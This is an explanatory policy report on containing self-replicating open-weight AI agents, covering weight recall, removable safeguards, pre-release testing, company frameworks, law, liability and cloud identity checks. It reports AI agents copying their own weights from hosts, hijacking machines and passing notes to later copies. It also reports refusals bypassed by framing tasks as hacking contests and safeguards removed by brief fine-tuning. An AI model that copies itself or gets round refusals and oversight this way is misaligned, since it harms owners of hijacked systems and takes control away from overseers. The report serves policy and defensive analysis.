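Governments might not learn soon enough that they are dealing with an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which players acted as senior US security officials during a global cyberattack. The players learned only in the second round, about a week into the simulated crisis, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

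Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and recommends prevention and planning with other countries before a crisis. The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data center, because they would not work globally, but suggests that they would be better wherever the targets are known. Replicas of an open-weight agent need suitable processors, many of which are in data centers that a power company can disconnect. Doing so would disrupt everyone else who uses the data center, but far fewer people than shutting down the internet would.

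## Rules on releasing weights and renting computing power

Police and hosting companies can act against replicas only once they exist. Governments and AI companies could act earlier by controlling which weights become public or who can get the processors to run them.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2, then withdrew them about a day later because the researchers had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded the weights, and some put them back online.

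A public hub such as Hugging Face can remove a model's page and block new uploads, but it can't delete copies that users have already downloaded. If, for example, 10,000 people had downloaded a model and 99.9% of them deleted it, ten people would still have it, and any of them could share it again.

Removing the page would barely hinder replicas either. Air and colleagues report that in most of Palisade's successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly from its host.

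The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Such an order could end the use of a closed model in Europe, but it would stop only the official downloads of an open-weight model.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests. The Qwen models often refused Palisade's instructions on the grounds that they involved unauthorized access, but Air and colleagues could get around the refusals by presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation.

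Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests. In 2024, Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade did this to Meta's Llama 3 on a single processor. It took one minute for the version with 8 billion parameters and 30 minutes for the one with 70 billion.

Most people never alter the open-weight models they download, and good alignment training makes it less likely that an agent will copy itself by accident. Air and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that standard alignment techniques do not apply to these models. But such training does little to stop someone who wants to build a worm.

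Some researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive further training. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested two leading methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented in 2025. Modest changes to the attack, such as different training settings, often defeated these safeguards.

### Testing and filtering before release

Since users can retrain an open-weight model, its developer should test what it could do after retraining. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as good as possible at hacking and dangerous biology. That version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and stayed below the level at which the company requires stronger safeguards.

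Such a test is much more informative than counting refusals, but it covers only the methods available when it is run. People will keep building better harnesses for a released model, and agents can learn from each other's work. Nolan reports that when small models in Anthropic's study left notes for later copies, their success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, with no change to the weights.

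Developers can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove texts relevant to biological weapons. The models still lacked this knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering did not harm their other abilities. But the models could use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt.

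Filtering would probably work less well against replication. Copying a model requires moving a large file, installing software and starting a server, and a useful programming assistant needs to know how to do all of these. Filtering out descriptions of attacks might make break-ins harder, but an agent can look up those descriptions. In the Toronto study, agents exploited flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

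### A head start for defenders

A developer could also give defenders access before publishing the weights. John Halstead and Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, asked cybersecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records how much this would help. Between 17 and 21 people answered each round of the survey, which ran from July 2025 to January 2026.

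Respondents considered a scenario in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build an exploit as powerful as WannaCry's within three months. If the model was openly available without safeguards, the median expert estimated a 41% chance that a data-destroying worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026, while the median forecaster estimated 15%. Each estimate was roughly three times what that group expected without the new capability.

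Halstead and Righetti then asked about two alternatives. In one, the model stayed closed and its developer trained it to refuse hacking requests. In the other, four large software companies and three vetted groups of security testers got an unrestricted version four months before the weights became public. The median expert and the median forecaster thought both policies would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

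Many expected a closed release to stop mainly less skilled attackers, since sophisticated ones could get around the safeguards or steal the weights. Several doubted that four months was long enough to fix everything the model might find. WannaCry supports this doubt. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the worm appeared, but a head start for software companies helps only if the owners of vulnerable machines install the patches in time.

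The survey is indirect evidence about self-copying agents because it asked about worms that people write with AI's help. A larger weakness is that it predates Claude Mythos, which produced 181 working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier Claude model had produced two in several hundred attempts. The median respondents expected the hacking capability between 2029 and 2032, depending on the group and the round. Halstead and Righetti now consider these forecasts conservative.

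Anthropic at first limited access to Mythos to about 150 vetted organizations, which gave defenders a version of the head start. How long it lasts depends on when another developer publishes a comparable model, which anyone may do. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, so defenders get roughly the head start that the survey described even if nobody plans it.

### What company frameworks require

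The companies' own documents bear out Air and colleagues' account that Anthropic and OpenAI dropped replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. None covers replication or hacking specifically. The threshold for misaligned AI might apply to an agent that secretly copied itself inside a major AI company, but it would not apply to a Qwen replica on a stranger's server. This version took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest in early December.

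OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories, which can delay a release. OpenAI puts "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" in a separate research category, for risks that could be severe but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. The 2023 version covered replication under a tracked category called model autonomy.

OpenAI may change its framework again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company announced a rewrite in August because the framework no longer fit its newest systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the old version on September 1, and no replacement seems to have appeared since.

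Google DeepMind has moved in the same direction. Its first framework, from 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The next version, in early 2025, replaced this with thresholds for AI research and deceptive behavior. In April 2026, the company added a tier of "tracked capability levels" in some areas (Google DeepMind, 2025).

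The companies had a reasonable case for the change if replication is dangerous mainly in combination with other abilities, because they can test those abilities directly. They can also limit replication by guarding the weights and monitoring their models. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds roughly 20% to computing costs. An open-weight developer can't monitor its model on other people's computers, so it has more reason to test for replication before release.

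The main Chinese developers have made only general commitments. Alibaba and DeepSeek were among 17 companies that signed safety promises in December 2024. The companies agreed to test their models for dangerous behavior but set no threshold for replication. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, had already promised at a summit in Seoul to define risks it would not accept, but the framework it later co-wrote for open-weight models leaves out loss of control.

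Shanghai AI Laboratory, which releases open-weight models, published an AI risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The accompanying tests measured self-replication as a separate risk. Most of the models tested were in the lowest risk zone for self-replication, and some reasoning models were in the middle zone.

### What the law requires

The EU, California, New York and China regulate some AI developers, but few of their rules apply to a model as small as Qwen3.6-27B.

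| Rules | When they apply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | General-purpose models, usually those trained with more than 10^23 operations | A copyright policy and a summary of the training data; open-source models are exempt from most other paperwork |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations, or if the Commission designates the model | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights |
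| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A similar group of large developers | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Services offered to the public in China | Security assessments and registration for some services, and control of illegal content |

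The AI Act comes closest to addressing replication. Its preamble lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks that developers should consider. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they must always assess four risks, including loss of control. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules, and it also covers loss of control. Legal requirements may therefore bring replication back into companies' assessments even where their own thresholds omit it.

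The AI Act also applies to foreign developers who make their models available in the EU, and it does not exempt open-weight models with systemic risk. But the code's security measures stop applying once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then download them. SB 53 likewise requires companies to explain how they protect unreleased weights, but not released ones.

China's rules focus on services within the country, so they have little effect on model weights that foreigners download. A non-binding government framework from 2024 mentions self-replication as a possible future danger.

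### A compute threshold applied to Qwen3.6-27B

The EU and US rules use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough measure of its capability. For each token in the training data, training takes about six operations per parameter. Alibaba reported training its earlier Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. If it used the same number for Qwen3.6-27B, the total is

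6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 operations.

This is a little over half the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and about a seventeenth of California's threshold. The model would have reached the EU threshold if Alibaba had trained it on about 62 trillion tokens. Even below that threshold, the Commission could designate it as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

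Qwen3.5-122B-A10B would count as even smaller because it uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for each token (the "A10B" in its name). Training it on the same amount of data would take about 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

These thresholds are poorly suited to identifying models that could copy themselves. An ordinary model trained on 36 trillion tokens crosses the EU threshold at about 46 billion parameters. At 2 bytes each, those parameters take up 93 GB, too much for one 80 GB processor. The models that fit most easily on a hijacked machine are therefore the ones most likely to fall below the threshold. A lower threshold would cover them, but also many harmless models from universities and small companies.

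People who remove a model's safeguards are even less likely to be covered. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Qwen3.6-27B, that would be about 2 × 10^24 operations. A modern data-center processor can perform about a millionth of that in half an hour.

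### Who pays for damage by a replica

Victims can't sue a replica, because it isn't a legal person and owns nothing. They could sue anyone who launched it on purpose or through carelessness, if they can find them. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously, but victims still have to prove the rest of their case.

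Suing the developer would be harder, because victims claiming negligence would have to show that publishing the weights was careless and that this caused the damage, even though somebody else launched the agent. They would have a better case if the developer had skipped tests that other companies considered standard. Licenses for open-weight models usually disclaim responsibility, but a stranger whose server was attacked never agreed to the license.

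New EU liability rules treat software as a product, so people harmed by a defect don't have to prove negligence. The rules apply to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. They exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a business activity, and courts may have to decide whether a company's free model qualifies. They also cover only harm to individuals, so a hospital could not use them to recover the cost of rebuilding its servers.

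The owner of a hijacked machine is usually a victim too, but could be liable for ignoring clear warnings that the machine was attacking others. If the replica had no identifiable sender, most victims would probably have to rely on their own insurance.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

Banks must verify their customers' identities, and governments could require the same of companies that rent out processors. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models. It had not finalized the rule by the end of 2025. The EU has no general requirement of this kind.

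India has gone further since 2022, when its national computer emergency response team began requiring data centers and cloud companies to record customers' verified names and contact details and keep them for five years after the customer leaves. If someone rented a server for a replica, these records would help investigators trace it.

Checks on large training runs would miss most replicas. A copy of Qwen3.6-27B needs one processor, so it would look like a very small customer. Even a population of copies that rented 10,000 processors could spread them over thousands of accounts. To link those accounts, providers would have to compare payment details and behavior across them, and perhaps across companies. Agents could also rent spare processors from private owners through small marketplaces.

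The checks would still make renting harder. Agents failed them in AISI's early-2025 tests, and a human who helps an agent pass them costs money and may talk to the police. If a replica has to earn the money to rent computing power, an extra cost for each account reduces the number of copies it can support.

But customer checks don't cover hijacked machines. If a replica took over a processor that somebody else had rented, India's rules would lead investigators to the legitimate customer. Export controls on chips have the same weakness, since they restrict who may buy a processor but don't stop a replica from hijacking one. Strict rules on renting could also push agents toward hijacking.

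### The case for open weights

Open weights help defenders as well as attackers. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines to search for security flaws without sending private data to an AI company. Security teams in poorer countries can use it without paying for every request, and no developer can suddenly block their legitimate work. Halstead and Righetti point out that safeguards on closed models restrict both attackers and defenders, and that it's unclear which side gains more from open release.

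Researchers also need the weights to study how models work and to test safeguards. Without the weights, the Fudan, Palisade and Toronto teams could not have studied agents that install their own models. A company can give selected researchers access to a closed model, but it can also choose which questions they study.

Open weights also protect users from the decisions of a few companies or governments. Halstead and Righetti report that in June 2026 a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend its Fable model for everyone. Foreign businesses that relied on Fable lost their service, while those using a downloaded model could carry on. This independence is a strong argument for open weights, but it also makes containment harder, because a model that nobody can switch off remotely stays available to criminals as well as hospitals.

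### The case against

Critics of open release emphasize that a developer cannot take back the weights of a model that turns out to be dangerous, whereas a company that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can restrict it the same day.

Supporters reply that a new release matters only if it adds to what attackers can already get. If a similar model is already available, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives defenders of a better tool. This is a good argument about any single release, but if each model is compared only with the one before, the public models may be far more dangerous after ten small steps than they were at the start. Developers could avoid this by also comparing each new model with a fixed standard, such as whether it can break into an ordinary company network and copy itself there.

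Another reply is that restrictions in one country would mostly move development elsewhere. The model that copied itself across four countries was Chinese, so a US ban on releasing weights would not have prevented the test. But only a few companies can afford to train models close to the frontier, so an agreement among their governments is conceivable. It would need to cover only the most capable releases.

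Governments have so far mostly encouraged open release. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, lets developers decide whether to release weights and promises them a supportive environment. The Biden administration had written export controls for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped that rule before it took effect. The EU places lighter duties on developers of smaller open-source models. China promoted open-source AI in its 2025 plan for global AI governance, partly as a way for other countries to avoid depending on American companies.
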